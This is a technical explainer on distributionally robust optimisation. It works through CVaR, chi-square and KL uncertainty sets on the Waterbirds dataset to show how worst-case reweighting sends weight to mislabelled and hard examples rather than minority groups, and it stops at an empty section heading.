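# How Worst-Case Reweighting Picks Out Mislabelled and Hard Majority Examples, and Why the Size of the Uncertainty Set Matters

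## Training against an adversary that reweights the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training a statistical model that has to work on data unlike its training data. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average error on the training examples, whereas DRO picks the model with the lowest error under the worst reweighting of those examples, with a limit on how unequal the weights can be. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to operations research. Machine-learning researchers adopted it largely to protect small groups whose errors are hidden by an average. In practice, much of the extra weight can go to examples with wrong labels, or to difficult examples from large groups.

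### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study models that rely on the wrong feature. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label the bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

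Label and background together define four groups. The two in which bird and background match are the majority groups, and the other two are the minority groups. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that 184 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird on water and 56 show a waterbird on land. A rule that used only the background would therefore label 95% of the training images correctly and the other 240 incorrectly.

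Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these data and measured 97.3% average accuracy on new images, with each group counted in its training proportion. On the worst of the four groups the accuracy was 60.0%. The pattern has outlived that network. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives 97.3% for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested two large image-and-text models, CLIP and SigLIP 2, without any training on Waterbirds, and found worst-group accuracies of 51.3% and 50.9%, about what a coin toss would give. (Their averages were only 74.5% and 72.4%, so some of that is plain weakness at the task.)

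### Risk, shift and missing group labels

A loss function assigns each example a number for how badly the model does on it, near zero when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. The risk of a model h on a distribution P is its expected loss:

R(h, P) = E_P[ℓ(h; x, y)]

where x is the image, y its label and ℓ the loss. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training set and gives every example the same weight. In Waterbirds the waterbirds on land hold 1.2% of that weight. If the loss on each of them rises by a whole unit, the average rises by 0.012, and a tiny improvement on the majority groups makes up for it.

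Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Group shift is a narrower case in which the proportions of the groups change but the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines this as subpopulation shift. The risk after a group shift is a weighted average of the group risks, so the worst possible shift puts all the weight on the group with the highest risk. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, measures performance in that case.

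Training images often come without labels for their backgrounds. With such labels, one could give the rare groups more weight, as methods like Group DRO do. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give two reasons why group labels may be missing, using speech recognition as an example: a service may not ask its users for sensitive information such as ethnicity, or its developers may not know in advance which groups need protection. Jo and colleagues add that group labels, where they exist, often cover only a small validation set. The training procedure does have the loss on each example, and the hope behind DRO is that high losses will reveal a neglected group.

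### A game over weights

One can write DRO as a game between two players. The learner picks the model h. The adversary picks a weight w(x, y) for every example, and the two pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

min over h, max over w, of E_P[w(x, y) · ℓ(h; x, y)]

The weights must be non-negative and average 1. "Adversary" is a name for the maximisation step in training. In the simplest version, the program computes each example's loss under the current model, finds the allowed weights that maximise the weighted average loss, and adjusts the model slightly to reduce that weighted average. It then repeats these steps with the new losses.

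Suppose the adversary gives each of the 240 minority images in Waterbirds a weight of about 10 and each of the other 4,555 images a weight of about 0.53. The average weight is still 1, but the minority groups now account for half of the total weight. The learner faces the same problem as it would with a dataset in which half of the birds stood on the unexpected background.

This holds in general: to choose weights is to choose a distribution. Each of n training examples starts with probability 1/n. Multiply it by a weight w_i, and the new probabilities w_i/n are non-negative and sum to 1, which makes them a distribution Q. In the other direction, start from any Q and let w be the ratio of the new probability to the old. Then

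E_Q[ℓ] = Σ q_i ℓ_i = Σ p_i (q_i / p_i) ℓ_i = E_P[w · ℓ]

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) uses the same identity for continuous distributions, replacing q_i/p_i with a ratio of densities. Q cannot give probability to anything that P cannot produce, so the adversary can make waterbirds on land common but cannot add a bird on a city street.

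The uncertainty set is the set of distributions, or equivalently weightings of the data, from which the adversary may choose. Without a further limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the example with the highest loss, and the learner would train only on that example.

### Three ways to limit the weights

The usual limit is an f-divergence, a measure of how far Q lies from P that depends only on the ratio of their densities, which is to say on the weights:

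D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)]

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Because the weights average 1, convexity makes the divergence nonnegative. The uncertainty set is a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution P, containing every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Three choices of f matter here.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is E[w log w]. A weight of zero adds nothing to it, and the contribution of a large weight grows slightly faster than the weight itself.

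The chi-square divergence is ½E[(w − 1)²], half the variance of the weights. It grows with the square of a weight, so it penalizes a few very large weights more than KL does. Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the half, so the same uncertainty set has twice the radius in their convention.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α caps each weight w at 1/α, which corresponds to an f in the general formula that is zero up to 1/α and infinite above it. In Levy and colleagues' finite-sample version, no example may receive more than 1/α times its normal share. The adversary then has to spread its weight over at least a fraction α of the data, and it does best by choosing the fraction with the highest losses. CVaR at level α is therefore the average loss on the worst fraction α of the data, and α = 1 gives ordinary training.

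Duchi and Namkoong place all three in a single family of divergences, indexed by how steeply f grows. KL has index 1, chi-square has index 2, and CVaR is the limit as the index goes to infinity. But the same radius allows quite different reweightings under KL and chi-square. A fairer comparison uses the setting at which the adversary can spread all its weight evenly over one group. If the group's share of the data is a, each example in the group gets weight 1/a and every other example gets zero, and the required setting follows from the definitions.

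| Uncertainty set | Condition on the weights | Setting at which a group of share a just fits | Value for 56 of 4,795 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | E[w log w] ≤ ρ | ρ = log(1/a) | ρ ≈ 4.45 |
| Chi-square | ½E[(w − 1)²] ≤ ρ | ρ = ½(1/a − 1) | ρ ≈ 42.3 |
| CVaR | w ≤ 1/α | α = a | α ≈ 0.0117 (ceiling of about 85.6) |

### The guarantee for groups of known minimum size

The case for using DRO without group labels rests on a short argument. Take a minority group whose share a of the data is at least α. Give its members the weight 1/a and everything else zero. These weights average 1, and none exceeds 1/α, so CVaR at level α allows them. The risk under this weighting is exactly the group's own risk. The adversary takes the maximum over all allowed weightings, and this is one of them, so

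risk of the group ≤ CVaR at level α

A learner that reduces the right-hand side therefore lowers an upper bound on the group's risk, without knowing which examples belong to the group or even that it exists. It only needs to know a lower bound on the group's size in advance. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives the version for N training examples, in which the average of the Nα highest losses bounds the average loss of the worst-off group. For Waterbirds at α = 1%, the average of roughly the 48 highest losses is at least the average loss on the 56 waterbirds on land, whichever images those 48 are.

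Hashimoto and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for chi-square balls, and *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combined the two by showing that the worst group's risk is at most CVaR at level α, which is at most the chi-square worst-case risk at radius ½(1/α − 1)². For small groups, that radius is far larger than necessary. Any weights between 0 and 1/α that average 1 satisfy E[w²] ≤ (1/α)E[w] = 1/α, so half their variance is at most ½(1/α − 1), without the square. With α set to the share of examples that are waterbirds on land, a radius of 42.3 is enough, whereas the published formula gives about 3,580. Both radii give the guarantee, but the larger one also allows many weightings that aren't needed for it.

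The guarantee concerns risk, but it also implies a bound on worst-group accuracy. With two labels and the usual logarithmic loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so a group's error rate is at most its risk divided by log 2. A more serious limitation is that a bound computed on training losses covers only the training examples. With default settings, Sagawa and colleagues' network labelled every training image correctly but reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group of new images.

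Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method with people. They trained word-prediction systems on 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard American English, without using the dialect of a tweet in training. Crowdworkers then retyped tweets using these systems and answered questions about them. In a simulation based on the answers, DRO raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, but left the other group slightly worse off. The populations were simulated and the gain in satisfaction was modest, but it went to the group that the method was meant to help. The result may have depended partly on the task, since next-word prediction has no hand-assigned labels that could be wrong.

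The proof above holds for any set of examples with a share of at least α, whether or not its members have a background, a dialect or anything else in common. There are about 10^131 ways to pick 56 images out of 4,795, and CVaR at that level bounds the average loss on every one of these sets at once. The waterbirds on land are one such set. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) makes the corresponding point about divergence balls, whose radius limits how much probability the adversary can move between sets of examples but not which sets it can choose. Hashimoto and colleagues expected their bound to be tight when everyone within a group has the same loss, and loose when a group that does well on average contains a small tail of very high losses, because the learner then focuses on that tail even though the group's average loss is already low. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on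 which other sets of examples the same ball protects, and whether any of them have higher losses than the minority group.

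## Mislabelled, hard and minority examples

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* lists three sources of high loss: membership of a rare group, complex patterns and wrong labels. The Waterbirds dataset can illustrate all three. A waterbird on land is a minority example. A gull on the ocean labelled as a landbird is a mislabelled example. A correctly labelled gull on the ocean is a hard example if the model misclassifies it because of an odd camera angle, since it has high loss without belonging to a rare group.

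A good model should treat these three kinds of example differently. It should learn a rule that covers the minority, here by classifying the bird rather than the background, because more waterbirds on land will appear when the model is used. It should learn the hard example if it has the capacity to do so without getting worse on other examples. It should ignore the wrong label and still predict "waterbird" for the gull.

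A model that doesn't fit a wrong label keeps a high loss on that example. If the model gives the true class a probability of 99%, its loss against the wrong label is −log(0.01), or about 4.6, and at 99.9% the loss is 6.9. By contrast, if a model that relies on the background gives a waterbird on land a 20% chance of being a waterbird, the loss is 1.6, and it falls as the model learns to rely on the bird instead. So as the model improves, label errors increasingly stand out as the examples with the highest loss.

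(None of this holds once a model has memorised its training set, as Sagawa and colleagues' network did, because the training losses then carry very little information. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* therefore uses regularisation and early stopping, which keep the losses apart.)

### What high loss selects

With the usual logarithmic loss, an example's loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to its recorded label. Two examples with the same probability therefore have the same loss, whatever the reason for that probability.

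Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured what this does to the mix of examples in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two separate teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images, so when a model and a label disagree, one can check which is wrong. By the newer relabelling, 11.1% of all the images have a wrong label, but the share is 28% among the quarter of the images that one standard network gets wrong. All 66 classifiers in the main comparison get the same 1,892 images wrong. Of the 1,833 on which the annotators reached a decision, 61% have a wrong label and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the models names, which is what most people would mean by a hard image.

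Guo also ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the recorded label. In an equally large set from the bottom of that ranking, 58% of the labels were wrong. The lowest probability means the highest loss, so a CVaR adversary at α ≈ 0.038 would select examples in much the same way and put more than half of its weight on wrong labels. The comparison is loose, because the classifiers hadn't trained on these images and a real adversary works with the training set. The share also depends on the relabelling (the older one gives 69% instead of 61%), and the two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images.

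### Forgetting, disagreement and other signals

Researchers have long looked for a better measure than the loss at a single moment. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) counted how often a network forgets each example, that is, classifies it correctly at one presentation and wrongly at the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 31.3% of the training images were never forgotten in any of five runs. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the share was 91.7%.

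Toneva and colleagues then gave random new labels to 20% of CIFAR-10. The relabelled images were the most forgotten, and the network learned none of them without later forgetting it. But frequent forgetting is not specific to wrong labels. In an appendix experiment, they kept the original labels and added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the images, and the pattern of forgetting resembled the one for wrong labels. They also removed 5,000 images at a time and retrained the network. Accuracy mostly fell further when the removed images had been forgotten more often. This trend reversed for the most forgotten images, which suggests that some of them were harmful, even though they ranked close to the most useful ones.

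The time at which a network first learns an example is a related signal, and it correlated moderately (0.56) with forgetting. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, rejected it because different architectures gave different orders. They settled on five other scores:

- how small a change to the image flips the prediction
- how far the prediction moves after further training on other data
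- how well an ensemble of models agrees
- how confident the ensemble is
- whether a model still gets the example right under differentially private training, which limits how much any small set of examples can affect the result

The scores were strongly correlated, and people who picked the least typical of nine images mostly chose ones that the scores ranked low. The cases where the scores disagreed are more useful. Some images had high ensemble scores but lay close to the decision boundary, and private training failed to learn them. Carlini and colleagues call these memorised exceptions, and they included "shirts" that looked like dresses or shorts. Other images, called "uncommon submodes", did badly only under private training, and they included every 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set. This division is fairly close to the one between wrong labels and small groups with a shared feature,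 but the memorised exceptions also include ambiguous and merely strange images.

Uncertainty also does a poor job of separating mislabelled examples from hard ones. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k over the classes k, is high when the model spreads its probability widely. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy during training on photographs of skin lesions. The curves for a mislabelled mole and a hard, correctly labelled one were almost indistinguishable, which is less surprising given that the formula for entropy doesn't include the label. They therefore count entropy as positive when the model's top prediction matches the recorded label and negative when it doesn't, then add up the values over all passes through the data. The signed entropy of a hard example typically starts negative and later turns positive,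 whereas that of a mislabelled example stays negative.

Li and colleagues tested the score by corrupting 10% of the labels, using the mistakes that a reference classifier tends to make. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged images that really are errors, rose from 35% to 48% on skin lesions and from 52% to 73% on prostate tissue. If both shares are equal, an F1 of 48% means that about half of the flagged images have correct labels. The study compares easy, hard and mislabelled images but does not treat rare groups as a separate category. A waterbird on land would probably look mislabelled by this measure, because a model that relies on the background predicts a different class from the label in pass after pass.

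Some published detection results look much better than this. *LiLAW (2025)* tested a margin score, which compares the model's score for the recorded label with its highest score for any other label, averaged over training. On CIFAR-100 with half of the labels corrupted at random, the margin score ranked a mislabelled image as more suspicious than a correctly labelled one with probability 0.968 (the AUROC). *Hard Samples, Bad Labels (2025)* still found moderate overlap between the margins of clean and mislabelled images under the usual loss, and two new loss functions reduced the overlap.

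However, a dataset with half of its labels wrong is an easy test for a detector. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the wrong labels and falsely flags 10% of the right ones. If half of the labels are wrong, 90% of the labels it flags are wrong. If only 0.5% are wrong, about 4% of the labels it flags are wrong. At that 0.5% rate, *Task-Agnostic Noisy Label Detection via Standardized Loss Aggregation (2026)* reports an AUROC of 0.859, against 0.765 for an earlier method.

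Other methods look for label errors in a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before predicting a class. *Adaptive Label Error Detection (2026)* searches the features for outliers, arguing that predictions alone are generally insufficient. TopoFilter, described in *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing (2026)*, assumes that clean examples form dense clusters and removes points that have too many neighbours with different labels. If the features mainly encode the background, a waterbird on land has landbirds as neighbours, so the filter would tend to remove it. Hard examples are also at risk. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection (2026)* acknowledges that its clustering may isolate correctly labelled but ambiguous images along with the errors.

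### How common label errors are

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates error rates for ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels conflicted with the predictions of models that had not trained on them. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example (or each one in a sample, for the two largest sets), and a label counted as an error if fewer than three of them thought it applied. This process confirmed errors in 2,916 of the 5,440 flagged ImageNet images. The estimated error rates are lower bounds because nobody checked the examples the algorithm didn't flag.

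Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, did look at all of ImageNet's validation images. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each object of an ImageNet class that a viewer would notice at once, with model predictions as optional help. They found about twice as many wrong labels. (Guo's 11.1% comes from the same annotations under a slightly different rule.)

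The last column of the table applies each rate to a dataset of 4,795 images, the size of the Waterbirds training set.

| Test set | Wrong labels | Source | Equivalent in 4,795 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.15% | Northcutt and colleagues | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.54% | Northcutt and colleagues | 26 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.90% | Northcutt and colleagues | 139 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 5.85% | Northcutt and colleagues | 281 |
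| ImageNet (photographs) | 5.83% | Northcutt and colleagues | 280 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | about 12% | Volkov and colleagues | about 575 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 10.12% | Northcutt and colleagues | 485 |

The label error rate is above 1.2% in seven of the ten test sets and above 5% in three. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images (56), and the two minority groups together make up 5% (240). It is therefore not unusual for label errors to be as common as examples from a minority group, though these rates come from the test sets of other datasets and don't measure how many errors Waterbirds contains.

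### Random and systematic errors

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, describe label noise by the probability that the true label y of an image x is changed to a given wrong label. Errors are random in the simplest sense when this probability is the same for every image and every wrong label. Most synthetic tests, including the relabelling of CIFAR-10 described above, use this kind of noise. Errors are systematic when the probability depends on something such as a visible feature, the annotator or the data source.

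Northcutt and colleagues concluded from their human checks that the errors in common benchmarks are mainly systematic. For example, a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player". Volkov and colleagues show a photograph of a sidewinder that ImageNet labels as a Saharan horned viper. To a non-expert, the two snakes look almost identical. They add that a majority vote among annotators averages out random slips but not a shared bias, and that ImageNet's labels typically come from the search query that retrieved the image. The labels for the chest X-rays in CheXpert, one of Li and colleagues' test sets, are derived from written reports and can differ from the majority vote of five radiologists.

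Random labelling errors have no feature in common, so a model can fit them only by memorising them one at a time. Systematic errors can share a feature, for example when they all come from the same hospital. They then fit the usual description of a minority group, a small set of examples that share a feature and on which the model does badly. If there are enough of them, the model may learn the error as a rule, which makes their loss low.

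Guo's counts suggest that low loss on wrong labels is common. Only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels are on images that all 66 classifiers missed. For each of the others, at least one classifier predicted the label that the annotators rejected, though with 66 attempts some of these matches must be chance. The pattern is consistent with how detectors perform when the noise becomes more realistic. In Li and colleagues' tests on skin lesions with half of the labels corrupted, the F1 of an older loss-based method called CORES fell from 83% under random noise to 43% when the errors followed typical confusions. The F1 of their own method fell only from 84% to 80%.

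### Three borderline cases

Some images have no single right label. Of the 2,916 ImageNet errors that Northcutt and colleagues confirmed, crowd workers agreed on the algorithm's alternative label for 1,428, saw both classes in 597 and neither in 293, and reached no majority on 598. If an image fits two classes equally well, the best a model can do is give each a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of log 2 that neither more training nor more capacity can reduce. Although such an image isn't strictly mislabelled, it belongs with the label errors for reweighting, since the model learns nothing from extra weight on it. High loss selects these cases too. Guo found that fewer than half of the annotators gave the official answer for 19% of the questions in VQA v2, a set of questions about images. Among the questions that six models all failed, the share was 66%.

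If a waterbird on land is mislabelled "landbird", a model that relies on the background predicts "landbird" and has a low loss. The adversary therefore gives the image no extra weight, although training on it reinforces the wrong rule. The same model has a high loss on a waterbird on water mislabelled "landbird", so the adversary gives more weight to it. That image's label and background also place it in a minority group, landbirds on water. If 5% of the Waterbirds labels were flipped at random, about 228 majority images would carry a minority combination of label and background, alongside 228 correctly labelled minority images. Half of the apparent minority would then be label errors, even if every image's background were known.

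A cluster of hard majority examples may turn out to be a group that nobody had listed. A hard example is defined as one outside any rare group, so which examples count as hard depends on which groups people know about. Someone with no record of the backgrounds would see the 56 waterbirds on land simply as difficult waterbirds. The serif 1s in MNIST are also a real subgroup without a label of its own, although ordinary models classified them well. Whether a label is wrong does not depend on the list of groups. One can test a suspected group by collecting new images with the shared feature and labelling them carefully. If the model also does badly on those, the cluster deserves the same protection as a minority group.

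## What the radius limits and what it leaves free

Once the model is fixed, each example i of the n examples has a known loss ℓ_i, and we can calculate the adversary's best weights w_i exactly. For all three uncertainty sets, the solution is a short formula that shows how much weight goes to label errors, to hard examples and to the minority.

### The best weights for a fixed model

Under CVaR with n examples, the αn examples with the highest losses each get the maximum weight of 1/α, and the rest get zero. If αn isn't a whole number, one example on the boundary gets the remaining weight, as in the closed form that Levy and colleagues give. With the 4,795 Waterbirds images and α = 1%, the 47 images with the highest losses each get weight 100, the next one gets 95, and the other 4,747 get zero.

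(Conventions differ here too. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) writes the cap as 1/(1 − α), so an α of 0.96 there is 0.04 here. It also covers a milder set, in which the adversary controls only a fraction ε of the total weight and the rest stays evenly spread. The solution is the same selection of the highest losses, on top of a minimum weight of 1 − ε for every example.)

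For chi-square, let μ be the plain average of the losses and Var their variance. Because the weights average 1, the gap between the weighted and the plain average is a covariance:

E[w · ℓ] − μ = E[(w − 1)(ℓ − μ)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(E[(w − 1)²]) · √Var, which is √(2ρ · Var) at the edge of the ball. The two sides are equal when w − 1 is proportional to ℓ − μ, so the best weights are

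w_i = 1 + √(2ρ / Var) · (ℓ_i − μ)

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, give the same formula for weights on whole groups. They omit the factor of ½ from the divergence, so a radius of ρ here is 2ρ in their paper. The formula is valid as long as it produces no negative weights. When the radius is too large for that, Levy and colleagues' general solution applies. Examples with a loss below a threshold η get zero weight, and the rest get weights proportional to ℓ_i − η.

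For KL, setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero shows that ℓ_i − λ log w_i must be the same for every example, where λ is the multiplier on the divergence constraint. Hence

w_i = exp(ℓ_i / λ) / average of exp(ℓ_j / λ) over all j

A search finds the λ at which the divergence equals ρ, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger radius. With the usual logarithmic loss, the weight at λ = 1 is proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. A minority example, such as a waterbird on land, gets a relative weight of 5 if p = 20%. A mislabelled gull gets 100 when the model gives the true class a probability of 99%, and 1,000 when that probability is 99.9%, so its weight rises from 20 to 200 times that of the minority example.

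### One thousand examples

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 examples and that, under the current model, all examples of one kind have the same loss:

- 860 easy majority examples with a loss of 0.1
- 60 hard majority examples with a loss of 1.0
- 40 minority examples with a loss of 1.5
- 40 mislabelled majority examples with a loss of 3.0

With two classes, a loss of 3.0 on a mislabelled example means the model gives the true class a probability of 95%, as it should. A loss of 1.5 on a minority example means it gives the correct label a probability of only 22%. The average loss is 0.326 and the variance is 0.412.

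Someone who knew that the minority made up 4% of the data would follow the guarantee for small groups and set CVaR's α to 0.04. The adversary then gives weight 25 to each of the 40 label errors and zero to every other example. At α = 0.08, it splits the weight evenly between the errors and the minority. At α = 0.14, the 60 hard examples also receive 43% of the weight, which leaves 29% each for the errors and the minority.

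For chi-square with ρ = 0.5, the factor √(2ρ/Var) is 1.557. A mislabelled example gets a weight of 1 + 1.557 × (3.0 − 0.326) ≈ 5.16, and the other weights are calculated the same way. KL with λ = 1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.66.

| Uncertainty set | Mislabelled | Minority | Hard | Easy | Share of all weight on errors | Share on the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
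| CVaR, α = 0.04 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| CVaR, α = 0.08 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 0.14 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 7.14 | 0 | 29% | 29% |
| Chi-square, ρ = 0.5 | 5.16 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 0.65 | 21% | 11% |
| KL, λ = 1 | 9.58 | 2.14 | 1.30 | 0.53 | 38% | 9% |

The guarantee still holds, because CVaR at 0.04 is 3.0, an upper bound on the minority's loss of 1.5. But the bound is twice the actual loss, and at this point in training the learner can lower it only by fitting wrong labels.

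The softer sets do better than that. Under chi-square, a minority example gets more than four times the weight of an easy one, so the method pushes the model towards the minority, but it also puts 21% of the weight on mislabelled examples instead of 4%.

### Weight never falls as loss rises

The errors get the largest weights in all of these cases, except where CVaR's cap makes them tie, and this doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Suppose a weighting gives a mislabelled gull with loss 3.0 a weight of 2, and a waterbird on land with loss 1.5 a weight of 5. Swapping the two weights only reorders the list of weights, so the average weight and the divergence stay the same and the new weighting is still allowed. But the total weighted loss rises by (5 − 2) × (3.0 − 1.5) = 4.5, so the first weighting cannot have been the adversary's best.

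The same exchange improves any weighting that gives a higher-loss example less weight than a lower-loss one. So in the adversary's solution, weight never falls as loss rises, for any f-divergence and any radius. Levy and colleagues use this in one of their proofs to consider only weightings ordered by loss, a restriction they call "free". They also show that the worst-case risk depends only on the distribution of the losses, so two datasets with the same list of losses have the same worst-case risk, even if the high losses belong to label errors in one and to a minority group in the other. Hu and colleagues attribute the ordering to the weights of different examples being "not tied together", which lets the adversary adjust each example's weight according to its own loss.

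If e label errors all have higher losses than the m minority examples, each error has at least as much weight as each minority example, so the minority's share of the total is at most m/(m + e). With 40 of each, this limit is one half, and CVaR at 0.08 reaches it. Suppose the Waterbirds training set had label errors at the rate that Northcutt and colleagues estimated for ImageNet, about 280 of them, and that all 280 had higher losses than the 56 waterbirds on land. Reweighting within an f-divergence ball of any size could then put at most a sixth of the weight on those 56 images. In ordinary training, the ratio of error weight to minority weight is e to m. When the errors have higher losses, reweighting by loss can only preserve or increase that ratio.

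Duchi and Namkoong point out that each of these worst-case risks is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, chosen to make the risk as large as possible. In the example, the chi-square weights at ρ = 0.5 are 65% ordinary average, 20% CVaR at 0.14, 6% CVaR at 0.08 and 9% CVaR at 0.04. Every component takes a fraction of the data from the top of the same ranking by loss. This also shows why the choice of f matters so little here, since changing f changes how much of each component goes into the mixture but not the ranking.

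### The equal-size argument

To guarantee anything about the minority, the ball has to be wide enough to allow the weighting "only the minority". In the example this gives weight 25 to each of the 40 minority examples and zero to the rest. Its chi-square divergence is ½(25 − 1) = 12 and its KL divergence is log 25, or about 3.22. The argument that such a ball fails when label errors are as common as minority examples rests on four premises:

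1. An f-divergence depends on which weights occur and how often, and not on who receives them.
2. The ball allows the weighting that spreads all the weight evenly over the m minority examples.
3. The training set contains at least m label errors.
4. The errors have a higher average loss than the minority examples.

Moving the minority's weights to the m label errors with the highest losses leaves the list of weights unchanged, so the ball must also allow this new weighting, which has a higher risk. The adversary will therefore never put all the weight on the minority, although the ball was made wide enough for exactly that weighting.

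The property of f-divergences is a mathematical fact, though it wouldn't hold for a distance measure that took the content of the images into account. The guarantee requires the condition on the ball, so it is lost if the ball is smaller. The other two premises, the number of errors and their losses, are empirical. The argument is not very sensitive to the number. If there are more errors than minority examples, the adversary can spread its weight over more of them, which lowers the divergence and makes the weighting more likely to fit in the ball. If there are fewer, the problem shrinks gradually. For example, with 20 errors instead of 40, CVaR at 0.04 puts half of its weight on the errors and half on the minority.

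Published formulas for the radius can make the problem worse. For a group that makes up 4% of the data, the chi-square formula of Zhai and colleagues gives a radius of 288, which allows the adversary to put all its weight on two of the 1,000 examples. That would make no difference here, because all the errors have the same loss, but in real data the two images with the highest losses could be very unusual.

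What the radius does limit is the total weight on any set of examples. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as before, a set that makes up a share a of the data can receive at most

a + √(2ρ · a(1 − a))

of the weight under chi-square. For any 40 of the 1,000 examples this is 24% at ρ = 0.5 and 100% at ρ = 12. The formula contains the size of the set and nothing else about it, so the 40 errors, the 40 minority examples and any 40 of the easy ones all have the same limit.

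### Turning the radius down, and up

Since the trouble comes from a wide ball, a natural response is to use a narrower one. Under chi-square, the extra weight of an example, w − 1, is proportional to √ρ. Cutting the radius from 0.5 to 0.125 halves the extra weight on everything: the errors go from 5.16 to 3.08 and the minority from 2.83 to 1.91. The extra weight on an error remains 2.28 times the extra weight on a minority example, at this radius and at every smaller one. At a radius of zero all the weights are 1, which is ordinary training. CVaR ends at the same place as α approaches 1, and KL as λ grows without limit. A smaller radius therefore reduces the damage from label errors and the help for the minority together. (Some methods shrink the radius as the dataset grows, but they aim at a confidence bound on the ordinary average loss and not at protection against shift.)

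A larger radius also does not always give the minority more weight. In the example, the minority's chi-square weight grows until ρ ≈ 4.04, where it reaches 6.2. At that point the easy examples have zero weight, and the minority has 25% of the total against 51% for the errors. Beyond that radius, the adversary can add weight to the errors only by taking it from the hard examples and the minority. The hard examples' weight reaches zero at ρ = 8, and the minority's reaches zero at ρ = 12, which is the radius the guarantee requires.

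KL behaves similarly. As λ falls, an example's weight grows while its loss is above the weighted average loss and shrinks once the average passes it. The average is 1.40 at λ = 1 and passes the minority's loss of 1.5 at a slightly smaller λ, so the weight of 2.14 in the table is, to two decimals, the largest that a minority example gets at any KL radius.

Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of f and ρ as an open question, but suggest two ways of tuning them. The first groups the data by the value to be predicted and picks the setting with the lowest loss on the worst held-out group. The second uses a small separate dataset from a population on which models do worse than average. Either could be useful, and in the example a good validation set might well favour a radius between 0.5 and 4. But tuning can't find a setting that gives the mislabelled examples less weight than the minority,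 because none of the available settings does.

### Losses that change during training

All of these weights are for a single moment in training. The adversary picks new ones as the losses change, so it can shift weight from the label errors to the minority later on, as one might hope, but how the errors lose their weight matters.

With CVaR at 0.04, the adversary gives the minority no weight until the model has lowered its loss on the errors from 3.0 to 1.5. If the model cannot tell the mislabelled gulls from the correctly labelled ones, it can do this only by becoming less sure about all gulls, from 95% to 78%. That raises the loss on each correctly labelled gull from 0.05 to 0.25, though the model still classifies these gulls correctly. A larger model can instead memorise the wrong labels one by one and leave its predictions for the other gulls mostly unchanged.

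Under the softer sets the minority has some weight from the beginning, and the objection has more force, but the observations so far are not encouraging. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, Zhai and colleagues found that the DRO training loss fell steadily while the accuracy on the worst group jumped up and down. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* looked at the 10% of images with the most weight after each pass through Waterbirds and through CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Under CVaR, the share of minority images among them was consistently well below the share under an adversary with restricted weights, and later passes didn't remove the difference. The comparison doesn't show what the other images were.

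### When the minority has the higher loss

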